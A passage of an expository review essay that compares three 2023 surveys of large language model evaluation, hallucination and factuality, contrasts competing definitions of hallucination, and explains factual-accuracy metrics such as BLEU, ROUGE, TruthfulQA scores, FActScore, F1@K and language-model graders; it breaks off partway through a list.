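# Surveys of factuality, hallucination and evaluation in large language models, and their overlap with out-of-distribution robustness

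## What the three surveys cover

A large language model is a program that continues text one fragment at a time. Its answers tend to read well whether or not they are true. Researchers study this problem under several names. Work on factuality examines how far a model's statements agree with established facts, while work on hallucination examines content that lacks support in the input, the training data or the world. The related subject of robustness covers how well a model performs when its inputs change. Much of that research deals with out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the model's training data.

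Factuality and out-of-distribution robustness overlap only partly. Some evidence links models' errors to gaps in their training data, but models also misstate things that the data covered many times.

Three surveys from 2023 cover these topics, and later authors often cite them together. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, July) reviews how researchers test these models in general. *A Survey of Hallucination in "Large" Foundation Models* (Rawte, Sheth and Das, September) collects work on hallucination, and *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October) covers factual accuracy.

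### From predicting words to answering questions

Developers make a language model in two stages. The first, pretraining, needs a very large collection of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model practises a single exercise on them: predict the next token from the ones before it. For a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T, the model's probability for the whole text is the product of its predictions at each position:

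P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Training adjusts the model's parameters (internal numbers) so that text from the collection gets a higher probability. To write new text, the program uses the predicted probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

After pretraining, a model may well continue a question with more questions. In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers teach it to answer by training it on examples of instructions followed by good responses. Many then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's responses and further training makes the kind they preferred more likely.

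Pretraining does not check whether sentences are true. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2, because so many texts mention Sydney and Australia together. Sampling tokens in proportion to these probabilities will produce "Sydney" about one time in five, in equally confident wording. Always choosing the most likely token would prevent this error, but it would not help when the most likely continuation is itself false, and such cases are easy to find. TruthfulQA, a widely used test, consists of 817 questions that people sometimes get wrong because of a common misconception. Wang and colleagues explain that a model may have learned the false answer by imitating human text.

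Fine-tuning on human feedback makes a model more truthful only to the extent that the people giving the feedback can tell true answers from merely plausible ones. Rawte and colleagues also attribute hallucination to the ability to generate plausible text from learned patterns, and they list biases in the training data and a lack of up-to-date information as further causes.

### Three surveys in four months

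Chang and colleagues sort the literature by what to evaluate, where to evaluate it and how. Most of the survey is about what to evaluate, which includes ordinary language tasks such as translation, summarising and question answering, as well as ethics, social science, mathematics, engineering, medicine, education and personality tests. "Where" refers to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. The preprint lists 46 of them in a table, some for general tasks, some for specific tasks and some that combine text with images or other media. "How" refers to scoring by computer or by human judges.

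The survey covers factuality in about a page, in a subsection on seven studies among the language tasks. It covers hallucination separately, under trustworthiness, in the same part of the survey as robustness. The table of benchmarks also has little on the topic. Only two of its 46 entries mention hallucination, and it omits TruthfulQA, which the factuality subsection describes as widely used. This coverage is thin, though the survey was not intended to be about factual accuracy.

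The survey by Chang and colleagues has the clearest publishing history of the three. *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* published it as a 45-page article dated March 2024. A library record gives June 2024, the date of the whole issue, so citations may give either month. The preprint had meanwhile kept growing. It cites the hallucination survey by Rawte and colleagues, which did not exist when the preprint first appeared in July 2023, so a revision must have added the citation.

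The survey by Rawte and colleagues is broader in one respect, because it covers foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad unlabelled data and then use for many purposes. The term includes image generators as well as chatbots. The survey divides the literature into text, image, video and audio. Its core is a table of 28 works that records whether each one detects hallucination, whether it mitigates it, and which task, dataset and evaluation metric it uses. Nineteen of the 28 are about text and two are about audio.

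The survey describes most works in two or three sentences. It gives few numbers, and the most striking are for media other than text. In one human evaluation of automatic video captions, 57.0% of the generated sentences contained factual errors. A short section near the end argues that hallucination can be useful to artists, who may welcome unexpected output.

The survey by Wang and colleagues is the most analytical. Its four parts cover what factual error is and what harm it does, how to measure it, where it comes from, and how to reduce it. Each part considers both models that answer from their parameters alone and models that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The discussion of harm includes court cases, among them one in which an American lawyer faced sanctions for submitting case law that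 a model had invented.

Wang and colleagues group the causes of factual errors by where the error arises. Some causes lie in the model, such as missing domain knowledge or outdated information. Others lie in retrieval. In one example, the retrieved document names the wife of Gerard III, Count of Guelders, and the model gives her name as the wife of Gerard I. The rest arise during generation, as when a model gives a wrong "yes" and then generates false details to support it. Neither of the other surveys covers causes in comparable detail, and this one is the most useful of the three for working out which errors come from unfamiliar inputs.

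### Shared authors and shared evidence

Six people wrote both the evaluation survey by Chang and colleagues and the later factuality survey by Wang and colleagues: Cunxiang Wang, Yidong Wang, Linyi Yang, Jindong Wang, Xing Xie and Yue Zhang. Wang and colleagues still criticize the earlier survey, fairly where factuality is concerned. They name it as one of those that "only scratch the surface of the broader landscape", and say that such surveys often overlook outdated information and factuality in specialist domains.

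Each of the three teams also claims to be first. Chang and colleagues describe their work as the first comprehensive survey of evaluation, and Wang and colleagues describe theirs as the first comprehensive study of factuality. Zhang, Li and colleagues had already surveyed hallucination in language models in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*. Rawte and colleagues call that survey "great" and "timely", and base their own claim to be first on covering images, video and audio.

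Chang and colleagues list fabricated information and erroneous facts in dialogue among the ways language models fail, and one of the two references they give for this is the survey by Rawte and colleagues. That survey contains no experiments of its own, so a reader looking for evidence has to go on to the studies it summarizes.

The surveys also draw on the same papers, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. For example, Chang et al. and Wang et al. both describe the same experiment, in which people graded the answers of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bing Chat to open questions.

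All three surveys cover SelfCheckGPT, a method by Manakul and colleagues for detecting hallucinations without an outside source. Chang and colleagues list three formulas behind it and report one finding, that the probability a model gives to its own sentence helps to show whether the sentence is factual. Rawte and colleagues describe the method's aim but report no results. Wang and colleagues explain how it was tested: GPT-3 wrote Wikipedia-style articles about people in a biographical dataset, annotators marked each sentence as accurate, slightly inaccurate or badly inaccurate, and the researchers measured how well different methods identified the bad sentences. Rawte and colleagues' table lists the task as question answering, whereas Wang and colleagues describe it as writing biographies.

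### How far to rely on them

Neither Chang and colleagues nor Rawte and colleagues state which databases they searched, which search terms they used, or how they decided which papers to keep. Systematic reviews, which are common in medicine, report these details so that others can repeat the search. The 46 benchmarks are a selection of "popular" ones, with no stated test of popularity, and according to a footnote, some are very likely missing.

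Wang and colleagues come closer, because they at least say what they leave out. They consider only undisputed, verifiable facts. They exclude models such as BERT that read text without generating it, and they mostly pass over summarisation, partly because the source documents are often not factual themselves. These are limits on the subject, though, and they name no databases or search terms when setting out their scope.

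The counts of nineteen papers on text and two on audio reflect what three people had collected by September 2023. They don't measure how often audio models hallucinate, or even how many papers on audio hallucination existed.

Rawte and colleagues seem to have chosen some papers by searching for the word "hallucination" and its variants. Their section on images opens with the "Hallucinator", a method that makes extra training examples for a model learning to recognise similar images, which has nothing to do with false output. The passage reads "we introduce the Hallucinator", although Rawte and colleagues did not introduce it. The sentence was probably carried over from the original paper's abstract. The video section includes a paper on filling in missing parts of footage, and the two audio papers are about generating music captions and producing sound from text. Without these papers, the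 survey's claim to cover every medium is much weaker.

Rawte and colleagues also misattribute a machine translation study, *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), to Pfeiffer and colleagues. Guerreiro and colleagues wrote the study. The reference list has no entry for it, and the entry for Pfeiffer is a different paper, on a multilingual model called mmT5.

The summary by Rawte and colleagues mentions the models and the more than 100 translation directions, but it also leaves out what the study found. The researchers reported hallucination rates well above 10% for some directions, with most of the problems in languages that have little training data and in translation out of English. ChatGPT failed differently from the other models, often by writing in the wrong language or continuing past the end of the source text. These findings are relevant to anyone interested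 in inputs unlike the training data.

The other, stranger misattribution concerns "Attributable to Identified Sources", a procedure in which human judges decide whether a given set of documents supports a passage. In the table, Rawte and colleagues twice credit it to a 2007 article in *The American Surgeon* about severe sepsis "attributable to" drug-resistant bacteria. Presumably a person or reference software matched on the word "attributable". The table is still usable as a list of titles from mid-2023, but it is unsafe to rely on for what any of those papers found.

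The evaluation survey's weakness is its conclusions. Chang and colleagues end their preprint's passage on question answering by writing that language models "showcase flawless performance on QA tasks". Yet in the factuality subsection, they report that GPT-4 and Bing Chat answered more than 80% of the questions correctly in the open-question experiment, still over 15% short of full accuracy.

The two statements cannot both be right, and the second is more credible because it is backed by named models and datasets and by human graders. "Flawless" seems to be based on some "near-perfect scores" that Chang and colleagues mention shortly before. They cite two papers for those scores, and the title of one, by Bai and colleagues, describes a language model as the examiner. That may explain a good part of the difference. Wang and colleagues report that, in the experiment with the human graders,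 GPT-3.5 could not reliably judge whether an answer was correct even when given the correct answer.

Chang and colleagues are also inconsistent about reasoning. They list logical reasoning among the things language models do well, but their conclusion names reasoning as a notable weakness. They scrutinize individual studies more carefully than their own overall verdicts. For example, they warn readers against a claim that GPT-3.5 could solve university exams in mathematics and engineering, because the researchers had accidentally put the correct answers into the prompts.

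The factuality survey also contains errors, though most are smaller. Wang and colleagues give the same reference number to two different Chinese-related exam benchmarks, C-Eval and AGIEval. In the TruthfulQA row of their benchmark table, GPT-4 scores about 29 and LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta, scores 53.37. These scores can't be compared, because one measures how often a model picks the right option from a list and the other measures the share of its answers that are true.

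One of their eight examples of factual error also breaks their own rule about undisputed facts. The model has to fill in a pronoun for someone called Aamari and writes "He", where the expected answer is "Xe". The prompt, as printed, doesn't show which pronoun is correct.

The scores in all three surveys are out of date because the models tested are from 2023 or earlier, such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. In a disclaimer, Chang and colleagues expect some of the weaknesses they describe to shrink and new ones to appear, and they advise readers to run experiments on current systems. All three teams promised to keep companion material up to date online. Wang, Liu and colleagues opened a repository for this, *LLM-Factuality-Survey*, but the updates seem to have stopped early, since a software index lists it as created "over 2 years ago" and last changed "about 2 years ago".

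The surveys' classifications of problems stay useful longer than the specific numbers they report, and the factuality survey has the best classification of the three. The original study is the best source for any particular number.

### Surveys since 2023

*Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the one that wrote the 2023 factuality survey, points out some of these weaknesses. It compares the earlier surveys of factuality and hallucination in a table and finds that they either lack in-depth discussion or are too specific to bring out the basic difficulties. It also finds that some of the field's concepts remain ambiguous. It takes up only eleven pages in the proceedings of a 2024 conference on language processing, so it is more of a guide to the open problems than a replacement for the longer surveys.

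*A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models* (Laskar, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2024), presented at the same conference, covers the subject that Chang and colleagues had surveyed a year earlier and adds a critical review of evaluation practice. Chang and colleagues organised the field by task, with separate headings for translation and summarising, while more recent reviewers describe a move towards testing broad capabilities that cut across tasks.

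## How factual error and hallucination are told apart

The three surveys of 2023 do not all define "hallucination" the same way. Rawte and colleagues use the word for content that is not based on factual or accurate information, so they judge an output against real-world facts. Chang and colleagues give much the same definition. For text, hallucination in this sense means nearly the same as factual error.

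Wang and colleagues try to separate factual error from hallucination. They define factuality as a model's ability to generate content that follows the facts, including common sense, world knowledge and specialist knowledge, with dictionaries, Wikipedia and textbooks as authorities. They define hallucination as content that is nonsensical, or untruthful in relation to certain sources. This definition draws on OpenAI and on Ji, Lee and colleagues, whose *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) covers the years before chatbots. A source can be a document that the user supplied, and if that document is wrong, an output that contradicts it can be a hallucination and still be true.

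Even surveys with separate headings for factual error and hallucination divide them loosely. The factuality subsection by Chang and colleagues includes a study by Honovich and colleagues, who checked only whether a text conflicted with its input, not with outside knowledge. An accurate summary of a false article would pass that check. Most researchers would call this faithfulness, meaning agreement with the text or instructions the model received.

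### A table with four boxes

Wang and colleagues set out their distinction in a table that crosses factual or non-factual with hallucinated or not. Rearranged as a grid, with their examples, it looks like this:

| | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual** | A true answer that is unfaithful to the prompt; a tale about a rabbit and a dog when the user asked for a rabbit and a wolf; "Paris, which is known for the Eiffel Tower" when the user asked only for the capital of France | A correct answer |
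| **Non-factual** | An entirely fabricated answer | "I don't know"; "Neil Armstrong" when the user asked who landed on the moon with Apollo 11; "various political and economic factors" as the causes of World War II |

The box for non-factual answers without hallucination is the oddest, because none of its examples is false. One example is the answer that Armstrong landed on the moon with Apollo 11, which is true but leaves out Buzz Aldrin. Another is the true statement that the Second World War had political and economic causes, and "I don't know" makes no claim about the world.

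Wang and colleagues use two definitions of factuality. In their abstract, they define the factuality issue as the probability that a model produces content inconsistent with established facts, so "I don't know" is not a factual error. It counts against a model only under their other definition, which concerns the capability to supply facts. Both properties are worth measuring, but a label that covers both does not distinguish a model that declines to answer from one that answers wrongly, which matters a great deal for scoring.

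The box also lacks its best-fitting example, a false statement that the model did not make up, such as an outdated answer. An outdated answer is false now, but the model has a basis for it. Wang and colleagues discuss outdated information separately from hallucination.

Calling the Eiffel Tower remark a hallucination because the prompt did not ask for it is even harder to defend. The prompt did not contain the word "Paris" either, so a rule against anything absent from the prompt would also make the correct answer a hallucination. The rule makes sense for a summary, which should add nothing to the document. A doctor who reads a summary of a patient's records needs to know that every line comes from those records, even if an added line happens to be true. A question comes with no such document, so the remark about the tower may be unnecessary, but only as a matter of style.

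In the rabbit and dog example, the model disobeyed the instruction, so "unfaithful" is a fair label, but "factual" is not, because a fairy tale has no facts to get right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such outputs "don't touch on factuality", but they have only two categories and still classify the tale as factual.

### An older use of the word, and an objection to it

Rawte and colleagues have a simpler definition but do not keep to it when choosing papers. The unrelated "Hallucinator" in their section on images comes from Wu, Hobbs and Hovakimyan (2023), in *Hallucination Improves the Performance of Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*. They train image models by making two altered versions of each picture, for instance by cropping it differently. The model turns each version into a vector, a list of numbers, and training pulls the two vectors, q and k, closer together. The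 Hallucinator supplies extra vectors for this exercise. It first pushes q slightly away from k:

q′ = (1 + λ)q − λk, with λ drawn at random between 0 and 0.1

A small network then combines q and q′ into a new vector, and training pairs this vector with k. Wu and colleagues report gains of 0.3% to 3.0% in classification accuracy.

According to Ji and colleagues, "hallucination" was first used in computer vision for useful techniques, such as sharpening an image beyond its recorded resolution or filling in missing parts. Researchers only later applied it to errors, such as captions that mention objects not in the picture. Some of the other stray papers in the survey by Rawte and colleagues, on filling in video and inserting people into scenes, fit the older sense because their systems are meant to invent content.

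Another objection to the word "hallucination" comes from psychology, where it means perceiving something that isn't there. A language model doesn't perceive anything. The word also suggests a malfunction, but a model produces true and false sentences by the same procedure.

Ji and colleagues explain the term by analogy. Hallucinated text is fluent and seems to rest on some real context, so it is hard to recognise at first glance, just as a hallucination is hard to tell from a real perception. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, claim only a "loose resemblance". The comparison supports little more than that, since in psychology the person who hallucinates is deceived, whereas here the reader is. The analogy explains why the name caught on, but it does not answer the objection about how the text is produced. A better name would still leave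 the harder problem of deciding what to compare the output with.

### Three choices of reference

Ji and colleagues classify hallucinations by comparing the output with a source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. In their example, a news text reports that the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, because the text does not mention those trials.

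An extrinsic hallucination may well be true, and Ji and colleagues note that it can even help by adding background. People want very little of it in summaries but accept more in casual conversation, where a system also has to be engaging. The source also varies by task. It is the document in summarising, and can be the earlier dialogue in conversation. For open questions, Ji and colleagues found no standard definition of hallucination, but most of the research they reviewed treated world knowledge as the source, which removes the difference between faithfulness and factuality.

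Chatbots made it normal to ask a question without supplying a document, and the use of "hallucination" changed as a result. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) observes that recent work on language models used the term only for non-factual or unverifiable statements, which excludes true and helpful information that a model adds to a source.

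Huang and colleagues divide hallucination into two main types. One is factuality hallucination, in which the output departs from real-world facts. It includes contradictions, such as crediting Thomas Edison with inventing the first practical telephone, and fabrications, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed.

Faithfulness hallucination, their other type, is output that departs from the user's input or from the model's own text. A model may fail to follow an instruction, for example by answering "What is the capital of France?" when the user wanted the question translated into Spanish. It may also contradict a supplied document or its own earlier text, as when it correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 and then gives x = 3.

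This scheme suits chatbots better than the older one, but its types overlap. For example, "x = 3" contradicts the previous line and is also false. The types in the two schemes also don't correspond. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a later survey, notes that a factuality hallucination may be either intrinsic or extrinsic.

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reject the idea of a factuality hallucination. They keep the two terms from the 2022 survey, which three of them (Yejin Bang, Ziwei Ji and Pascale Fung) also worked on, but redefine one. An intrinsic hallucination is still inconsistent with the input, while an extrinsic hallucination is now inconsistent with the model's training data. They treat truth about the world separately and call it factuality.

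Bang and colleagues do not count a false statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Suppose that a model's training data end in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics. "Tokyo" is false, because Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues count it as a factual error. They treat popular misconceptions the same way, whereas Huang and colleagues list "Thomas Edison invented the light bulb" as a hallucination that the model learned from its training data. Bang and colleagues therefore regard TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, as a test of factuality that many people mistake for a test of hallucination.

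They also argue on practical grounds that factual error and hallucination need different remedies. A model that abstains when it lacks information will hallucinate less, but it still needs a source such as current documents to supply the missing knowledge. This is a good reason for developers to distinguish the two problems, though the distinction matters less to users, who get a wrong answer either way.

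A more serious difficulty is that outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. In one of their tests, software writes 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, and every wrong answer counts as a hallucination. But the training data also contain many other web pages. If one of them has the same mistake, the test counts the answer as a hallucination even though it doesn't meet the definition. For material outside the training data, the researchers invent names of species, medicines, businesses and products, and check that no such thing exists. This stand-in is sounder, since newly invented names are unlikely to have appeared in the training data.

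Other researchers have adopted the new meaning only in part. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) includes both meanings of "extrinsic" in one definition, and illustrates it with both the Parisian tiger and the vaccine trials in China. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the split between factuality and faithfulness hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) separates hallucination from factuality and uses the HalluLens tests. Readers still have to check which definition a recent paper used to calculate its hallucination rate.

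### Five answers, five sets of verdicts

The differences are easiest to see on the same outputs. The verdicts below apply each group's definitions to five answers, most of them taken from the examples above:

1. **Outdated.** The model with data up to September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics.
2. **True but unfaithful.** A document places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town. The user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris".
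3. **Invented.** A user asks about Storyhouse, a non-existent bookshop in Hong Kong, and the model praises its collection of novels.
4. **Extra detail.** The model adds the Eiffel Tower to its answer about the capital of France.
5. **Abstention.** The model answers "I don't know" when a user asks who landed on the moon with Apollo 11.

| Answer | Wang and colleagues | Rawte and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
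|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | Non-factual, probably not hallucinated | Hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination | Factuality hallucination | Factual error only |
| True but unfaithful | Factual but hallucinated | No hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination | Faithfulness hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination |
| Invented | Non-factual and hallucinated | Hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination | Factuality hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination |
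| Extra detail | Factual but hallucinated | No hallucination | No hallucination | No hallucination | No hallucination |
| Abstention | Non-factual, not hallucinated | No hallucination | No hallucination | No hallucination | No hallucination |

In the column for Ji and colleagues, world knowledge is the source wherever the user supplied no document. If the prompt alone were the source, the detail about the Eiffel Tower would become an extrinsic hallucination, and so would "Paris".

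All five groups would call the invented bookshop a hallucination, and none would call the abstention one. They disagree about the other three answers. The outdated answer divides them most evenly and is also the most directly connected with a change between training and use. Two studies of the same answers to questions about recent events could therefore report different hallucination rates, one high and one low, because they define the term differently.

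### Whether "hallucination under distribution shift" means anything

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. To test whether this shift makes hallucination more common, researchers would sort inputs into familiar and unfamiliar ones and compare hallucination rates. What they can learn depends on the reference they check the model's outputs against.

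When hallucination is judged against the input, researchers can compare its rate on familiar and unfamiliar material. They can have a model summarise ordinary news reports and then, say, records from an unfamiliar trade, and count the statements in each summary that the source document does not support. The comparison is informative because whether a document supports a statement does not depend on the training data, so the rate on the unfamiliar records could be higher, lower or the same.

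Researchers can also compare a model's output with real-world facts, provided they fix a date. The training data may contain many near-copies of a question about the latest Olympics, and the model can still get it wrong because the correct answer has changed. A study that does not record whether the questions or the answers changed will confuse these two kinds of shift.

The training data are a much more awkward reference, because they define both things that the researchers want to compare. An input is unfamiliar if it differs from the training data, and an output is a hallucination if the training data do not support it. When a topic is entirely absent from the data, every specific answer is a hallucination by definition, and the model can avoid one only by abstaining. A hallucination rate of 100% among attempted answers would follow from the definition alone. A study can still measure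 how often the model attempts an answer, as Bang and colleagues do with their invented names. The full comparison is meaningful only when the input is unfamiliar in form, such as a question in a rare dialect about a fact that the training data contain.

Taken strictly, this reference can even turn correct answers into hallucinations. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, counts a true statement s as a hallucination if no single item x in the training data X supports it:

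for all x ∈ X, x ⊭ s

The symbol ⊭ means "does not support". It makes some sense to call a lucky guess a hallucination, since the model had no good basis for it. But the formula tests each item separately. If one document gives the town where a woman was born and another gives the town's country, neither alone supports a statement about her country of birth, so a model that combined them correctly would count as hallucinating. People want models to draw such conclusions on new inputs, so a definition that penalises this is poorly suited to studying distribution shift.

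In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) define hallucination as inaccurate world modelling that the user can observe. They propose that researchers state their reference by specifying, for each study, which world they mean and which source prevails in a conflict. In the Cape Town example, "Paris" is a hallucination if the document prevails and a correct answer if world knowledge does. Stating these choices would make the disagreements in the table visible before anyone compared rates, though it would not settle which choice is best.

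A companion benchmark, *HalluWorld* (2026), tests models in artificial environments whose facts the researchers control completely, so there is no doubt about what the models' answers should be checked against. *HalluWorld* goes too far in concluding that its results demonstrate that hallucination is fundamentally a failure of world modelling, because Liu and colleagues had already defined it that way and no test result could have shown otherwise.

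## How factual accuracy is scored

To score factual accuracy, researchers need something to compare a model's output with and a rule for comparing them. Wang and colleagues sort these rules into four groups. Rule-based metrics apply a fixed formula, neural metrics use a trained network to compare two texts, human metrics rely on people's judgments, and LLM-based metrics use another large language model as the judge. Most of the assessments they reviewed in 2023 used rule-based metrics, which are easy to run and give the same result every time. Several prominent tests published since then use language models as graders, probably because fixed formulas handle differences in wording badly.

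### Comparing words

The simplest formula is exact match, which gives an output 1 point if it is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. It works for one-word answers such as "Canberra", but it gives "The capital is Canberra" 0 points.

BLEU and ROUGE give partial credit. BLEU, from machine translation, measures how many of the output's words, and runs of two, three or four words, also occur in the reference. ROUGE, from research on summarising, measures how much of the reference turns up in the output. Suppose the reference is "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019." Two possible outputs score as follows:

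| Output | True? | Exact match | BLEU | ROUGE (single words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021. | No | 0 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| American regulators cleared an Ebola vaccine for the first time in 2019. | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

The false sentence shares 8 of its 9 words with the reference, along with 7 of its 8 word pairs, 6 of its 7 triples and 5 of its 6 runs of four. BLEU multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root:

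(8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6)^(1/4) = (5/9)^(1/4) ≈ 0.86

The true sentence has no run of three words in common with the reference, so one of the fractions in its BLEU score is zero, which makes the whole product zero. (Many programs add a small correction that lifts the score slightly above zero.) Both metrics score the false sentence higher, BLEU by almost the full length of its scale. Wang and colleagues describe the ROUGE family as "a comprehensive measure of the factual accuracy of generated text". This is wrong, because ROUGE measures how closely the wording resembles a reference, and changing one digit can make a true sentence false.

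The QUIP-Score, another metric in their list, has a similar weakness. It measures how much of an output consists of exact passages from a large collection of text, such as the training data. A model that repeats a popular misconception word for word from that collection would score very well.

Neural metrics handle paraphrase better. BERTScore uses BERT, an older language model, to turn the words of both texts into vectors that reflect their meaning in context, and then measures how close the vectors are. BLEURT further trains BERT on human ratings of sentence pairs. Either metric would probably treat "cleared" and "approved" as close in meaning here. But "2019" and "2021" also appear in very similar contexts, so the wrong year might lower the false sentence's score only slightly.

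### Scoring probabilities

Researchers can avoid the problem of wording by supplying the candidate answers. TruthfulQA, the set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, has a multiple-choice form with two scores. Both scores use the probability that the model assigns to each candidate answer as a continuation of the question.

MC1 uses a list with one true answer. The model gets a question right if it gives the true answer the highest probability, and its final score is the share of questions it gets right. MC2 uses a list that may contain several true answers, and divides their total probability by the total for all the answers. For example, suppose two true answers have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02, and two false ones have 0.04 and 0.01. The MC2 score is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. If the MC1 list contains the first true answer and both false ones, the model scores 0 because a false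 answer has the highest probability.

Neither score measures what a model would write without a list of answers to choose from. TruthfulQA is also now too easy for its scores to distinguish the best models. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the older tests that modern models have saturated.

Probabilities also make it possible to score a model's confidence. The Brier score takes the probability fᵢ that a model gives to its answer being right and compares it with the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

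BS = (1/N) · Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A model that is 90% confident in each of ten answers and gets nine right scores 0.09. If it gets only five right, it scores 0.41.

Calibration, a separate property, is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 50% and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated. But its Brier score is 0.25, where 0 is perfect, and its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which half to trust.

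### Checking statements against evidence

One way to score factual accuracy is to check a text against documents. In "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS), human judges receive a passage y and a set of evidence A, and decide whether a listener would agree with the sentence "According to A, y". The passage scores 1 if the evidence supports everything in it and 0 otherwise. Long answers usually mix true and false statements, so a single score for the whole text loses most of the information. A later version scores each sentence and averages the results, so a passage with three supported sentences out of four gets 75% instead of 0. During development, researchers approximate the human scores with a model trained to recognise whether one text follows from another.

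Attribution therefore tests faithfulness, and the result depends on what the judges check about a citation. HalluHard, a test by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, checks separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. It covers law, research, medicine and programming, and starts from 950 questions, each with two follow-ups. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, web search cut the rate of citations to missing or wrong sources by Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, from 38.6% to 7% on the research questions. The rate of claims that the sources did not support fell from 83.9% but was still 29.5%, so confirming that a cited paper exists is not enough to show that it supports the claim.

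FActScore breaks the text down further, into atomic facts. The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three: that she was born in Warsaw, that she was born in 1867 and that she won two Nobel Prizes. A judge checks each fact against a source such as Wikipedia, and the score is the percentage that the source supports. In the first study, human judges scored biographies by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, a system with web search. The scores ranged from 42% to 71% and were lower for more obscure people. All three systems are now several generations old, so these scores are only of historical interest.

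The percentage measures precision, so a model can score higher by saying less. If a model writes 20 atomic facts and the source supports 14, it scores 70%. A more cautious model that writes 8 facts and gets 7 right scores 87.5%, though the reader learns half as much. Every fact also has the same weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. A true statement also counts against the model if Wikipedia doesn't mention it.

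Wei, Yang and colleagues addressed the first of these problems in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Their benchmark, LongFact, has thousands of prompts on 38 topics that call for long answers. Their metric, F1@K, adds a target K, the number of facts that a reader would like to get. With S supported and N unsupported facts, the calculation is:

P = S / (S + N)

R_K = min(S / K, 1)

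F1@K = 2 · P · R_K / (P + R_K)

P is the same precision as before, and R_K, the recall, rises with each supported fact until the answer has K of them. An answer with no supported facts scores 0. If the reader wants 20 facts (K = 20), the long answer above has a precision and a recall of 0.70, so it scores 0.70. The short answer has a precision of 0.875 but a recall of 7/20, or 0.35, so it scores 0.50.

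With K = 7, both answers have full recall and the order reverses, with the short one scoring 0.93 and the long one 0.82. The two tie at K = 9, so for these answers, raising K from 8 to 10 changes which model looks better. No value of K is correct for every reader, so researchers should state the K they used next to the score. F1@K also gives every true fact equal weight, so a biography of Curie that leaves out the Nobel Prizes can still have perfect recall.

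### Language models as graders

Checking thousands of atomic facts by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers began using language models to do it. An early example is GPT-judge, a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on TruthfulQA answers labelled true or false. Its training data included every question in the test, so it can grade TruthfulQA answers but doesn't show that a model can judge truth in general.

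The same researchers trained another model to grade informativeness and multiplied its score by the truthfulness score. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by answering "I have no comment" to all 817 questions.

The reliability of such graders depends heavily on their task. If a grader is given the correct answer, it only has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. Otherwise, it has to find evidence or rely on its own knowledge, which may contain the same mistakes as that of the model under test.

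For the harder task, Wei, Yang and colleagues tested a grader that splits an answer into facts, searches Google for each one and decides whether the results support it. On about 16,000 facts, the grader agreed with paid human annotators 72% of the time. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and found the grader right in 76 of them. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from human error, so agreement with annotators is a good measure of a grader only when the annotators are careful.

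Grading short answers is the easier task, and it has not required the most capable model. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) compared four models as graders and chose a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash because it matched manual grading better than the other three, including GPT-5, a more capable model overall. Repeating the whole test ten times with a sample of models hardly changed the scores. This shows that the procedure is consistent, but not that it is accurate, since a grader could make the same mistake every time.

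Haas and colleagues looked for the cases in which the grader of SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual answers, is unsure of itself. They had it grade each response ten times, at a setting that makes its output much more random than usual, and then read the responses with the most conflicting grades. Four patterns stood out:

- The answer was correct but came with extra information, or corrected an assumption in the question.
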